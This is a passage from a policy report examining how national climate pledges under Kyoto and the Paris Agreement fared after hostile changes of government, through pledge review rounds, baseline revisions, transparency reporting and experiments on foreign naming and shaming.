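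According to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026), the UN's annual Emissions Gap Report estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century if countries other than the United States kept their pledges, 0.3°C more than the previous year's estimate. The report attributes part of the increase to the US abandoning its pledge. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) covers the same report but puts the increase at only about 0.1°C.

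### Canada left and Australia stayed

Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 with a target of 6 percent below 1990 emissions. Canada had long been off track by the time Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006, when emissions were roughly a quarter above the 1990 level. Harper had campaigned against the protocol for years and made no serious attempt to close the gap. In 2010 his government pledged to cut emissions 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020, which would have left them slightly higher than in 1990.

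In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the Kyoto Protocol. He said that complying would cost about C$14 billion and that the protocol didn't cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period in which Canada had to meet its target. Parliament repealed the law for implementing Kyoto, and in 2013 the government closed the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, an official body that had assessed its climate plans.

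This is close to what Melnick and Smith's model predicts for a pledge set too high, since Harper's government had little to gain from partial compliance. A country that missed its Kyoto target faced a deeper cut in the following period, but its government could avoid that penalty by leaving.

Canada has not left a climate agreement since. Justin Trudeau's Liberals, who replaced Harper in 2015, inherited a target of cutting emissions to 30 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. They kept it, joined the Paris Agreement, introduced a national carbon price and in 2021 raised the target to 40 to 45 percent. But by 2023 emissions were less than 10 percent below the 2005 level. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, took over in March 2025 and almost immediately cut the carbon price on consumers to zero. That November he reached an agreement with the oil-producing province of Alberta under which the federal government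 would drop a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. He left the 2030 target unchanged.

In Australia, Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition won the September 2013 election after promising to repeal Labor's carbon price, which had started at A$23 a tonne in July 2012. Parliament repealed it in July 2014. Abbott replaced it with a fund that paid companies to reduce emissions, and in 2015 his government cut the target for renewable electricity from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours a year. He closed the Climate Commission, which informed the public about climate science, within days of taking office. He also tried to abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets, and two public bodies that fund clean energy, but he couldn't get this through the Senate, and all three still existed when he left office.

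The target survived in only one of the seven turnovers, Abbott's in Australia. His government kept the national target of 5 percent below 2000 emissions by 2020 and added one of 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. However, the Coalition had already accepted the 2020 target in opposition, and that target was fairly undemanding. Abbott objected mainly to the carbon price, which makes this the least clearly hostile of the seven turnovers.

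Labor returned to power in May 2022, raised the 2030 target to 43 percent and wrote it into law that September. In 2025 it added a target of 62 to 70 percent by 2035. The Liberal Party, the larger partner in the Coalition, responded in November 2025 by abandoning its support for net-zero emissions by 2050. It said it would remove the targets from the law but stay in the Paris Agreement. If it governs on that basis, Australia will probably set weaker targets and do less to meet them, but remain in the agreement.

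### Brazil and Argentina rewrote their pledges

Jair Bolsonaro talked about leaving the Paris Agreement during his 2018 campaign for the Brazilian presidency, but he stayed in after taking office. In December 2020 his government renewed Brazil's promise to cut emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Brazilian scientists had meanwhile revised their estimate of 2005 emissions upwards, so the same percentage allowed much more pollution:

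| Pledge in force from | President | Estimated 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Promised cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Temer | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | Bolsonaro | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2022 | Bolsonaro | 2.6 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 2023 | Lula | 2.6 | 53% | 1.2 |

In 2022 Bolsonaro could say that he had raised the target from 43 to 50 percent, although Brazil had allowed itself to emit more than it had promised in 2016. The government's use of better data about the past did not justify allowing another 0.4 billion tonnes in 2030. It could have adjusted the percentage instead, as Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government did in 2023.

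Brazil's delivery on its pledges suffered more visibly. Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021. In 2019 Bolsonaro dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, which froze hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from Norway. Lula reopened the fund in January 2023, and by 2024 deforestation had fallen to about 6,300 square kilometres. The recovery was probably faster because Brazil's satellite monitoring and environmental police had survived, though with less money and support.

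Argentina's Javier Milei, who has called climate change a socialist lie, took office in December 2023. He reduced the environment ministry to an undersecretariat and ordered Argentina's negotiators home three days into the 2024 UN climate summit. By 2026 environmental spending had fallen to 0.03 percent of the national budget, according to ABC Color's *Fondos ambientales caen al 0,03 % del presupuesto en la Argentina* (2026). Grupo de Diarios América's *Política climática* reported that almost 90 percent of the country's environmental commitments had been suspended or had lapsed.

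But Milei has stayed in the Paris Agreement, and in autumn 2026 his government filed a new pledge. It caps net emissions at 375 million tonnes in both 2030 and 2035, according to Enerdata's *Argentina's NDC 3.0 caps net emissions at 375 MtCO2eq* (2026). The previous cap for 2030, set in 2021, was 349 million tonnes, so the new one is about 7 percent higher. The pledge came after two years of delay and just before a UN summit in Turkey that Argentine negotiators were due to attend (Avramow, *Falta de ambición*, 2026). FARN, an Argentine environmental group, criticised contradictions in the country's climate commitments, and Economía Sustentable's *Argentina tiene plan climático con metas sin una hoja de ruta* (2026) describes the plan as targets without a road map.

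The two caps aren't fully comparable, because Argentina has also changed how it counts emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that grades national climate policies, recently improved Argentina's rating. According to Ámbito's *COP31 de Turquía*, the group attributed the improvement to the new counting method and a recession, and still rated the country "highly insufficient". Here too, emissions fell without the government doing more.

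### Turnovers after which little broke

Most new governments accept the climate pledges they inherit or want stronger ones. The same countries and the United Kingdom have had at least nine such changes of government since 2015.

| Other turnover | Membership | Ambition | Delivery | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada 2015, Harper to Trudeau | Kept | Kept, later raised | Strengthened | Strengthened |
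| Brazil 2016, Rousseff to Temer | Kept | Kept | No clear change | Kept |
| Argentina 2019, Macri to Fernández | Kept | Raised | No clear change | Kept |
| US 2021, Trump to Biden | Restored | Raised | Strengthened | Restored |
| Australia 2022, Morrison to Albanese | Kept | Raised | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| UK 2022, Johnson to Truss, then Sunak | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
| Brazil 2023, Bolsonaro to Lula | Kept | Raised | Strengthened | Restored |
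| UK 2024, Sunak to Starmer | Kept | Raised | Strengthened | Kept |
| Canada 2025, Trudeau to Carney | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Kept |

Brazil's Paris pledge survived a change of government in 2016. Dilma Rousseff's government drew it up before Congress removed her from office. Her successor, Michel Temer, from a different party, ratified the Paris Agreement within two weeks and kept her target. In Argentina, Alberto Fernández tightened Mauricio Macri's 2030 emissions cap from 483 million tonnes to 359 million, and later to 349 million.

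In Britain, Boris Johnson pledged in December 2020 to cut emissions to 68 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. Rishi Sunak kept that target and said he remained committed to net zero by 2050. But in September 2023 he postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, exempted about a fifth of households from a planned phase-out of gas boilers, and scrapped a proposal to make landlords insulate their properties. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour restored the 2030 date for petrol and diesel cars, though it allowed hybrids until 2035. That November it pledged a cut of 81 percent by 2035.

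No British government has yet taken office opposed to the pledge, but one could after the next election. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act of 2008, which makes the country's targets legally binding. Nearly all Conservative MPs had supported the act. Reform UK, a right-wing party that led national opinion polls through much of 2025, also wants to abandon net zero.

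Sunak and Carney both weakened policies meant to deliver their countries' climate pledges but kept the headline targets. Keeping a 2030 target carried little political risk for a leader in 2023 or 2025, because someone else might be in office when it fell due. A carbon price or a ban on petrol cars affects voters much sooner.

### Did other countries follow the United States out?

There is some evidence that the US rejection of the Kyoto Protocol under George W. Bush led other governments to pull back. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, announced in 2002 that his country would not ratify the protocol either, and it stayed out until Labor won in 2007. Canada cited the absence of the United States as one of its arguments for leaving, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the period after 2012. These governments had their own reasons to dislike Kyoto, so it is hard to know how many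 would have stayed if the United States had.

Nothing similar has happened under the Paris Agreement. The United States was still the only country ever to have left when its second exit took effect in January 2026, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, and no other country has left since. AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) reported that China's environment minister told other governments in June 2026 that the absence of individual countries would not even slow the process. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that 197 nations were due to be represented at that November's summit in Turkey, with the United States absent for the second year running. Some delegates were already discussing an American return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

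A few politicians have threatened to leave the Paris Agreement. Bolsonaro did so before his election. In the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte said in 2016 that he would not honour the agreement, which the previous president had supported, but he ratified it the following year. Milei's government said in 2024 that it was reconsidering its position. In New Zealand, the ACT party, then a junior member of the governing coalition, called in 2025 for the country to leave unless other members agreed to reform the agreement, but the prime minister rejected the idea.

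Milei's decision to stay in the Paris Agreement is particularly informative because he was no admirer of it and did follow Trump elsewhere. In February 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization, Argentina announced that it would leave too. Perhaps Milei saw little to gain from leaving a climate agreement that allowed him to write a weaker pledge.

A country that leaves a climate agreement can do damage even if no others follow. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported an international plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan. Biniaz told Carbon Brief that American negotiators had often brokered compromises, so the remaining countries could find it harder to agree without them. Depledge is more optimistic because she thinks the shift to cleaner energy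 has now gone too far to reverse, though she believes an American exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat.

### How often countries leave agreements, and what it costs them

Exits are also rare outside climate policy. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), the largest study of such exits, used news reports and archives to identify 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen in recent years. The study estimates that governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave, and that about half of the countries that do leave come back.

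Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when their power was declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments often demand changes by threatening to leave, and that a declining country has reason to do this while it still has influence. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. Bolsonaro and Milei fit this finding, since both stayed in an agreement they disliked. Trump partly fits the bargaining theory. He offered to renegotiate the Paris Agreement in 2017, but the 2026 exit from the UNFCCC is hard to see as a negotiating tactic because he was sending nobody to negotiate.

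One country's exit doesn't usually cause others to leave, but it is more likely to when that country is powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed over the next five years. The United States is also powerful, which makes it more striking that no other country followed it out of the Paris Agreement.

These figures cover only formal organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* counts more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties of all kinds, using UN treaty records from 1919 to 2019. It finds that states leave environmental treaties more often than security treaties, and that some of the countries most prone to leaving, including Canada and Sweden, are among those most involved in international cooperation.

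Leaving a treaty harms the state that leaves, though not very much. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) examined how other countries respond when a state leaves a treaty that still binds its other members. He used 222 such exits between 1945 and 2010, excluding those that followed an earlier exit from the same treaty. For each exit, he counted how often other countries went on to ratify treaties that the leaver already belonged to, and compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries that had never joined it.

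The remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the country that left over the following seven years, relative to non-members. In Schmidt's example of a typical treaty with 25 members, the members together would normally have made 368 such ratifications in that time but made about 339. Non-members did not change their behaviour. Members' ratifications had not started to fall before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating for some other reason.

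A loss of this size is unlikely to deter a leader who doesn't want many new treaties anyway. The timing also weakens the deterrent, because seven years is longer than an American presidential term and much of the loss may fall on a successor. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties also did less harm than exits from economic and security treaties, since they reduced cooperation only in the same field. But nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, so almost every potential partner of the United States has reason to resent the broken promise.

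Schmidt's data exclude informal agreements and cannot show what happens when a government stops complying without formally leaving. Harper's first five years in office would not count as an exit, nor would anything Bolsonaro or Milei has done.

### How many promises survived

After the seven hostile turnovers, four governments ended their country's membership, six lowered their ambition and six cut institutions. Four stopped delivering on the pledge, and the other three weakened delivery. After the nine other turnovers, no government ended membership, lowered ambition or cut institutions, but two weakened delivery.

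Four of the seven hostile turnovers led to an exit, but only two of the five countries left, and Trump was responsible for two of the exits. Of the four hostile turnovers that concerned the Paris Agreement, two led to an exit, both by the United States. The sample also overrepresents dramatic cases, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to leaders like Trump and Bolsonaro than to one like Duterte, who changed his mind. Hostile successors therefore probably leave less often than four times in seven.

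Governments that left a climate agreement had usually stopped carrying out their pledges first. Harper's government gave up on Canada's Kyoto target years before it withdrew from the protocol, and Trump stopped carrying out the US pledge under the Paris Agreement more than three years before his first withdrawal took effect. All four governments that stopped carrying out their pledges eventually left, while the three that only weakened their implementation stayed in.

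Much of the damage to climate ambition was temporary. In five of the seven cases, a government friendlier to climate policy has since taken office and set stronger targets than its hostile predecessor left. Argentina and the United States have not yet had such a change of government.

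## Did regular review hold climate pledges in place or raise them?

Argentina's government under Milei still filed a climate pledge in 2026, though it was late and weaker. Over three rounds of national pledges (NDCs), most countries kept filing, but fewer met each successive deadline. The pledges grew clearly stronger only once, in 2020 and 2021.

### Three rounds of pledges

| Round | Deadline | Parties on time | Parties by a later date | Yearly change in energy emissions if countries keep their pledges |
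|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Well in advance" of the December 2015 summit | All but 48 | All 194 current parties | +0.6% |
| Second | End of 2020 | 73 | About 155 by December 2021 | About −1% |
| Third | 10 February 2025 | 13 | 154 by August 2026 | +0.4%, or −0.3% with conditional pledges |

The punctuality figures for the first two rounds come from *Countries missing deadlines to submit climate plans more than half the time* (2023), by IIED, a London research institute. The figures in the last column come from the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. They cover carbon dioxide emissions from energy use, which have grown by about 1.1 percent a year since 2010. Conditional pledges are extra cuts a country promises to make if it gets outside help, usually money.

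The second round of pledges went best. The pandemic delayed the 2020 summit by a year, and many countries used the extra time. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* assessed 35 governments that had filed new targets by December 2021. It judged 23 of the targets stronger than before and 12 no stronger.

Progress then slowed sharply. At the Glasgow summit in November 2021, all parties agreed to update their pledges by the end of 2022, but only 34 did. From 2022 to the November 2024 summit, 69 countries filed updates. Climate Action Tracker judged 5 of these stronger and 37 no stronger, and did not assess the other 27. The 37 probably include all 27 members of the European Union, which file a joint pledge, so the count probably overstates how many pledges failed to improve. In September 2023, IIED counted 20 countries whose ambitions had weakened over time, most significantly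 Brazil and Russia, and six whose ambitions had stayed the same.

In the third round, 13 of 195 parties met the deadline. Dunne (2025) calculated in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* that the countries that missed it produce 83 percent of global emissions. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate office, called September the real deadline because the UN would then add up the pledges (Borenstein, 2025, Associated Press). But only 64 parties had filed by the end of September, according to the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (UNFCCC, 2025). Another 53 filed in November, around the time of that year's summit in Brazil, and the total reached 128 by the end of the year. The second round had reached about 155 at a similar stage.

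The treaty's compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing pledges and reports. Parties then filed 75 new NDCs between October 2025 and March 2026, and the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) credits the committee's work with some of them. But most of the 75 arrived in the November surge, so the summit was probably a stronger incentive than the committee's letters.

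By 10 July 2026, 149 of the 194 remaining parties had filed pledges, according to the *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of the PAICC, the treaty's compliance committee. Twelve parties with missing pledges or reports had never answered the committee's letters. The UN had 154 pledges by the end of August, and Argentina filed in the autumn. That leaves about 40 parties in breach of one of the treaty's few binding duties. The next round of pledges is due in February 2030.

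Filing on time is weak evidence of durability. The United States was one of two G7 countries to meet the February 2025 deadline, but the Biden administration had filed the pledge, and Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement three weeks before the deadline. In July 2026 the agreement's compliance committee (PAICC) complained that the public registry still marked pledges from non-members as "active". The American pledge is presumably one of them, since no other country has left.

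Trump's exit also explains part of the weakness of the third round. The IEA left the American pledges out of its estimate, so the countries that filed are not entirely responsible for the slower cuts since Glasgow. The UN's estimate shows a similar effect. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, the UN calculated in October 2026 that the new pledges would bring emissions 6 percent below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9 percent with conditional pledges. Its estimate a year earlier was 10 percent. Between the two estimates, the American pledge dropped out and real pledges replaced the UN's assumptions about countries that hadn't yet filed.

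But the remaining governments did little to make up for the loss. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* found that almost none of the 40 governments the group follows had tightened their 2030 targets by November 2025. A year later, its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) concluded that the third round had not meaningfully improved the outlook.

### How a pledge can get weaker while it looks stronger

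Raised and lowered targets are hard to count because many pledges are percentage cuts from a baseline that the government also chooses. Ulloa (2025), in *Turning national climate plans into better instruments of change*, warns that a country can raise its percentage cut after adjusting the baseline in its own favour.

A hypothetical country emits 100 million tonnes a year. It projects that without new policies it will emit 150 million tonnes in 2030, and it pledges to emit 20 percent less than that. Five years later it raises the pledged cut to 30 percent, but it also raises the projection to 180 million tonnes.

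| | First pledge | Second pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Projected 2030 emissions without new policies (million tonnes) | 150 | 180 |
| Promised cut | 20% | 30% |
| Emissions allowed in 2030 (million tonnes) | 120 | 126 |

The promised cut is ten percentage points larger, but the country may now emit 6 million tonnes more. Under the new projection, it would need to cut emissions by about 33 percent just to keep its original promise.

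A change in accounting can loosen the pledge further. Suppose the second pledge also lets the country subtract the 10 million tonnes its forests absorb, which the first pledge did not count. The country can then emit 136 million tonnes from everything else, 13 percent more than the first pledge allowed.

Brazil's 2020 pledge under Bolsonaro had the same flaw, although the revised number in that case was an estimate of past emissions. Projections are even easier to inflate, because nobody can later measure what emissions would have been without the policies. According to the IEA, most emerging and developing economies have pledged cuts against a baseline of faster growth. Nigeria has dropped this approach and now promises to cut emissions to 32.2 percent below their 2018 level by 2035.

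Governments sometimes have good reasons to revise a baseline, such as better data or faster economic growth. The pledge itself has weakened if it allows more tonnes of emissions in the target year than it did before the revision, counted under the same accounting rules.

Even a lower limit may have no effect on emissions. If existing policies would already bring the hypothetical country's emissions down to 110 million tonnes, it can lower its limit from 126 to 115 million without doing anything new. Climate Action Tracker groups such updates with unchanged targets.

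A government that dislikes its predecessor's pledge can therefore submit a new one on schedule, announce a larger number and avoid most of the criticism, because observers have to redo the arithmetic to see that the new pledge is weaker.

### What the first global stocktake changed

The first stocktake ended at the Dubai summit in December 2023. Governments agreed that their combined pledges were insufficient and set shared goals, including tripling renewable energy capacity, doubling the rate at which energy efficiency improves and moving away from fossil fuels.

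The stocktake's results did reach the people who wrote the next pledges. Of the 64 NDCs that the UN examined in 2025, 88 percent referred to the stocktake, according to Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward — but too slowly, finds UN report* (2025). The UNFCCC also found that 89 percent of these parties had set targets for their whole economy, up from 81 percent in their previous pledges. Whole-economy targets make it harder for a country to meet its target in one sector while emissions grow in another.

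The stocktake had much less influence on the size of the cuts, probably because it covers only collective progress. Each government can agree that the total is too small and still regard its own share as fair. In *Post-Paris*, Raiser (2021) compared the Paris reviews with five older review systems for human rights, trade, finance and labour. The Paris reviews shared many of the features that had helped those systems work, but they had two major shortcomings: nobody assesses whether a country's policies are adequate, and the process lacks the capacity to carry out its reviews effectively.

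Governments have also struggled to build on the shared goals. The 2025 summit made no formal progress on how to move away from fossil fuels. The next one, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Stiell said afterwards that the process could be reformed.

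### The work it created inside governments

To write an NDC, a country has to collect data on its emissions and ask several ministries about their plans. In many poorer countries, the Paris schedule has helped make this regular work. The UN Development Programme's *A Decade of the Paris Agreement* (2026) found that 88 percent of developing countries with new pledges were building permanent systems for tracking progress in place of occasional reports. Donors have helped pay for this. According to C2ES (2025), an American think tank, a programme set up under the agreement secured funding for every developing country's first two progress reports.

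UNDP also concludes that the agreement's mechanism for raising ambition "is working", though not fast enough. UNDP isn't neutral, because the UN system helped prepare 71 percent of the new pledges that developing countries filed by the end of 2025. Given that share, it is also unclear how much of the work those countries could do themselves.

Ulloa, whose institute has supported many countries with their NDCs, describes governments that treat the update as a formality, prepare it at the last minute and leave much of it to outside consultants. The problem extends beyond small or poor states. Raiser found that Brazil, South Africa, India and China all lacked a systematic process for drawing up their international pledges, which remained detached from domestic climate policy. Those findings date from 2021, so some of the four may have improved since.

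Whether officials or consultants prepare a pledge matters when a government changes. Officials who maintain an emissions inventory and know which policies affect it can keep working under a new minister, though the minister may ignore them. Consultants usually leave once the government has filed the pledge, so whoever prepares the next one may have to start again.

### Pledges and policies drifted apart

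The Paris system depends on countries taking two steps in turn. A government adopts policies that put it on course for its pledge, then makes a stronger pledge that requires more policies. NewClimate Institute, a German research group that helps to run Climate Action Tracker, tested whether this happened in 25 countries. Its researchers compared each country's original and updated 2030 targets with the emissions they projected under existing policies. NewClimate Institute found that 18 countries were on course for their original targets but only 11 for their updated ones. The results divide the countries into three groups:

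| On course for the original target? | On course for the updated target? | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Yes | No | 7 |
| No | No | 7 |

The 11 countries on course for both targets already had policies that would bring their emissions below both, so the updated pledge called for no new effort. Seven others had done enough to meet their original target and then set one that required more, as the Paris system intends. The last seven had not adopted enough policies to meet even their first pledge. The researchers found that almost a quarter of the 25 countries had raised their ambition without sufficient policies behind it, which means most of these seven raised their pledges anyway.

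On this evidence, the update worked as intended in fewer than a third of the countries. Oil and gas producers, and countries that rely on fossil fuels for growth, were especially likely to raise their pledges with little effect or not to raise them at all. A higher target can still be useful to a government that is already missing its old one, for example by giving campaigners something to cite. But raising it too far could be risky, because in Melnick and Smith's model a successor who sees no chance of meeting the pledge may stop trying.

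The pledges often contain little about how a country will meet them. Ivan Savin and colleagues used software to analyse more than 300 NDC documents, which ranged from under 100 words to tens of thousands. According to ESCP Business School, where Savin works, the analysis found that rich countries tended to give precise targets but few details of their policies. The EU's first pledge ran to about 1,000 words. Biden's 2021 pledge to halve American emissions had a two-page implementation plan with no binding rules or financial mechanisms. Some poorer countries, such as Ethiopia, gave far more detail. A short document gives reviewers very little to check, even where there are extensive climate laws, as in the EU.

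Globally, the pledges now require only slightly more than existing policies would deliver. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The UN's figures are 2.8°C and 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). All these projections are far above the treaty's goal, so the small gap mostly reflects undemanding targets rather than good compliance. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern.

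Governments have promised much more for later dates. Climate Action Tracker estimates that warming would be 2.1°C if they also met their binding long-term targets, most of which are to reach net-zero emissions around the middle of the century.

### Does the agreement deserve credit for the fall in projected warming?

Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to projections of warming this century, which have fallen from more than 4°C to less than 3°C since 2015, according to the World Resources Institute (WRI), an American research organisation. Growth in global emissions also slowed, from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), though the later period includes the pandemic.

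The agreement could have contributed by giving governments a common temperature goal and making the need for net-zero emissions part of the negotiations. Annual summits also put pressure on leaders to arrive with something to announce. The surge of pledges in November 2025 is good evidence that summits can at least get governments to submit them. Raiser reviewed the research on the agreement and found mixed evidence that it works, and thought its most promising feature was its ability to spread norms and help countries learn from one another.

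Cheap clean energy is the main rival explanation. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A government that builds solar farms because they cost less than coal plants would build them without a pledge. But this is only partly a separate explanation, since subsidies and targets helped make the technology cheap. The same summary reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Many of those policies began before 2015, though, and evidence that they work doesn't show that the agreement caused them.

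Comparing members with non-members can't isolate the Paris Agreement's effect, because nearly every country joined at about the same time. UNDP instead compares projections, reporting that the new pledges would put 2035 emissions about 12 percent below 2019 levels, whereas the projection before the agreement was a rise of 20 to 48 percent. This overstates the agreement's effect, because it credits Paris with the whole difference, including the part due to cheaper technology, and assumes that countries will keep their promises. The UN has since lowered the 12 percent figure to 6 percent.

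The WRI argues that it is a mistake to blame the agreement for rising emissions, since its designers never intended it to carry out policies or force countries to meet their goals. That is a fair defence, but by the same reasoning governments, rather than the agreement, deserve most of the credit for the policies they did adopt.

Nearly all the progress came before or during the second round of pledges. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies stayed at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, and it has since risen to 2.7°C, mainly because of updated data and methods. The third round was the first to follow a global stocktake and the first with regular progress reports from nearly all the larger countries, yet it produced the least improvement. Political conditions were also much worse, with wars, trade disputes and an American exit, and governments might have retreated further without the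 review cycle. Even so, the agreement more likely helped to set countries' direction in its first six years than kept raising their ambition afterwards.

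## Do public reporting and naming and shaming make promise-makers comply?

Countries began filing regular progress reports under the Paris Agreement at the end of 2024, and AI developers began answering a similar questionnaire a few months later. Supporters of both schemes hope that governments and companies will try harder to keep a promise if others can see them fail. This approach requires a promise precise enough to test, data on performance, someone willing to judge that performance, an audience that cares, and consequences for breaking the promise.

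*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) reviews research on why governments comply with treaties that nobody enforces. Precise wording helps because it leaves a government fewer plausible ways to deny a violation. The review also describes the political scientist Xinyuan Dai's theory that monitoring bodies with no power to punish can still improve compliance by giving voters new information about their own government, but only if many voters want the government to comply.

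### Who files climate progress reports

The first progress reports, officially called biennial transparency reports, were due on 31 December 2024. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that 105 parties had filed by 27 February 2025 and 90 had not. None of the 90 was among the mostly industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention. The Biden administration filed the American report before leaving office.

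The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, according to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026), while everyone else had to meet the deadline. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a binding duty (88 percent) had filed everything required. The UNFCCC's counts imply that only about 28 of the 75 parties with a choice (37 percent) had reported. Poor countries and small islands also have fewer officials to do the work, so the legal duty probably explains only part of the gap. The comparison is still discouraging for AI, where most of the reporting set up by the founding texts is voluntary.

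Fewer countries have completed each later stage of the process. By mid-November 2026, 140 parties had reported, including most of the larger countries, experts had finished 112 reviews, and 80 parties had answered questions from other governments. These figures come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the Antalya summit that governments failed to adopt. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* describes the first round as a solid start, with constructive expert reviews. Its main criticism is that governments and campaigners paid far less attention to the public stage than the system's designers had expected.

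The treaty's compliance committee can't make up for this. When twelve countries ignored its letters, it invited them to its next meeting, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026).

A hostile successor can also avoid the reporting process altogether. The next transparency reports under the Paris Agreement are due on 31 December 2026, but the United States no longer has to submit one.

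### Who says that a country has fallen short

UN reviewers check whether a report is complete and consistent, but they don't grade a country's effort. Independent groups such as Climate Action Tracker do, with ratings that run from "1.5°C compatible" to "critically insufficient". The tracker bases these ratings on public statistics and its own projections, so it doesn't need governments' cooperation.

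Fransen and Meckling (2026), in *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, point out that these outside trackers concentrate on the largest emitters. They interviewed 40 people who helped design climate pledges, including ministers and heads of delegation, about what their governments wanted to achieve.

The interviews suggest that the prospect of criticism mostly makes the people who write pledges cautious, so scrutiny can improve delivery by making pledges less ambitious. Officials who worried about their country's credibility preferred targets they were confident of meeting. One feared that foreigners would treat a deliberately difficult target as an ordinary promise and blame the country for missing it.

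Credibility mattered more to the largest emitters, as one would expect. It also mattered more to the less democratic governments in the sample, which surprised Fransen and Meckling because voters in a democracy can punish a government for breaking its word. They think leadership turnover may explain this. An interviewee from a democracy described a president who expected to have left office before having to answer for a 2030 target, while an interviewee from a one-party state said its leaders expected to be in power in 2050 and so had to be sure they could deliver.

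Some officials have tried to use international pledges to bind their successors. In Costa Rica, the officials responsible for the country's pledge under the Paris Agreement, known as its nationally determined contribution (NDC), expected the next administration to want a different climate policy. They didn't think they could pass a law in time, so they put their commitments into the NDC, hoping that international registration would give them some protection. Melnick and Smith's model predicts this kind of behaviour, but the protection depends on how much the next government fears criticism.

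### How Americans react to foreign criticism

The most detailed evidence on whether criticism changes domestic opinion comes from four survey experiments in the United States. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked people to imagine that the country had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. In the main experiment, 2,884 participants in 2018 read that the government then passed laws that cut emissions by 25 percent, by 5 percent or not at all. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

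| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% | −1 |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% | −22 |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% | −3 |

Foreign criticism changed opinion only when the government had done part of what it promised. When the government had done nothing, few people approved even without foreign criticism, so criticism could not lower approval much further.

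Without criticism, a government gained only 9 points of approval by making the full cut instead of the small one. If other countries criticised it only for falling short, it gained about 30. Criticism also reduced the gain from making the small cut instead of doing nothing, from 47 points to 26, but that was still a gain.

Approval for the small cut dropped 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so a Republican president would still lose some support among Republican voters for a half-hearted effort. In a later experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, whether the critics were American allies made no clear difference.

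Governments can also respond to criticism. In one experiment, with 1,160 people, the damage fell from 22 points to 8 when the government agreed with its critics, apologised and promised to do more. In another, with 1,214 people, the government told other countries to stop meddling, and the damage was still 16 points. This reply softened the criticism for Republicans and independents but backfired with Democrats. Apologies are easy to make, and Tingley and Tomz don't know how long the public would keep accepting them from a government that never did more.

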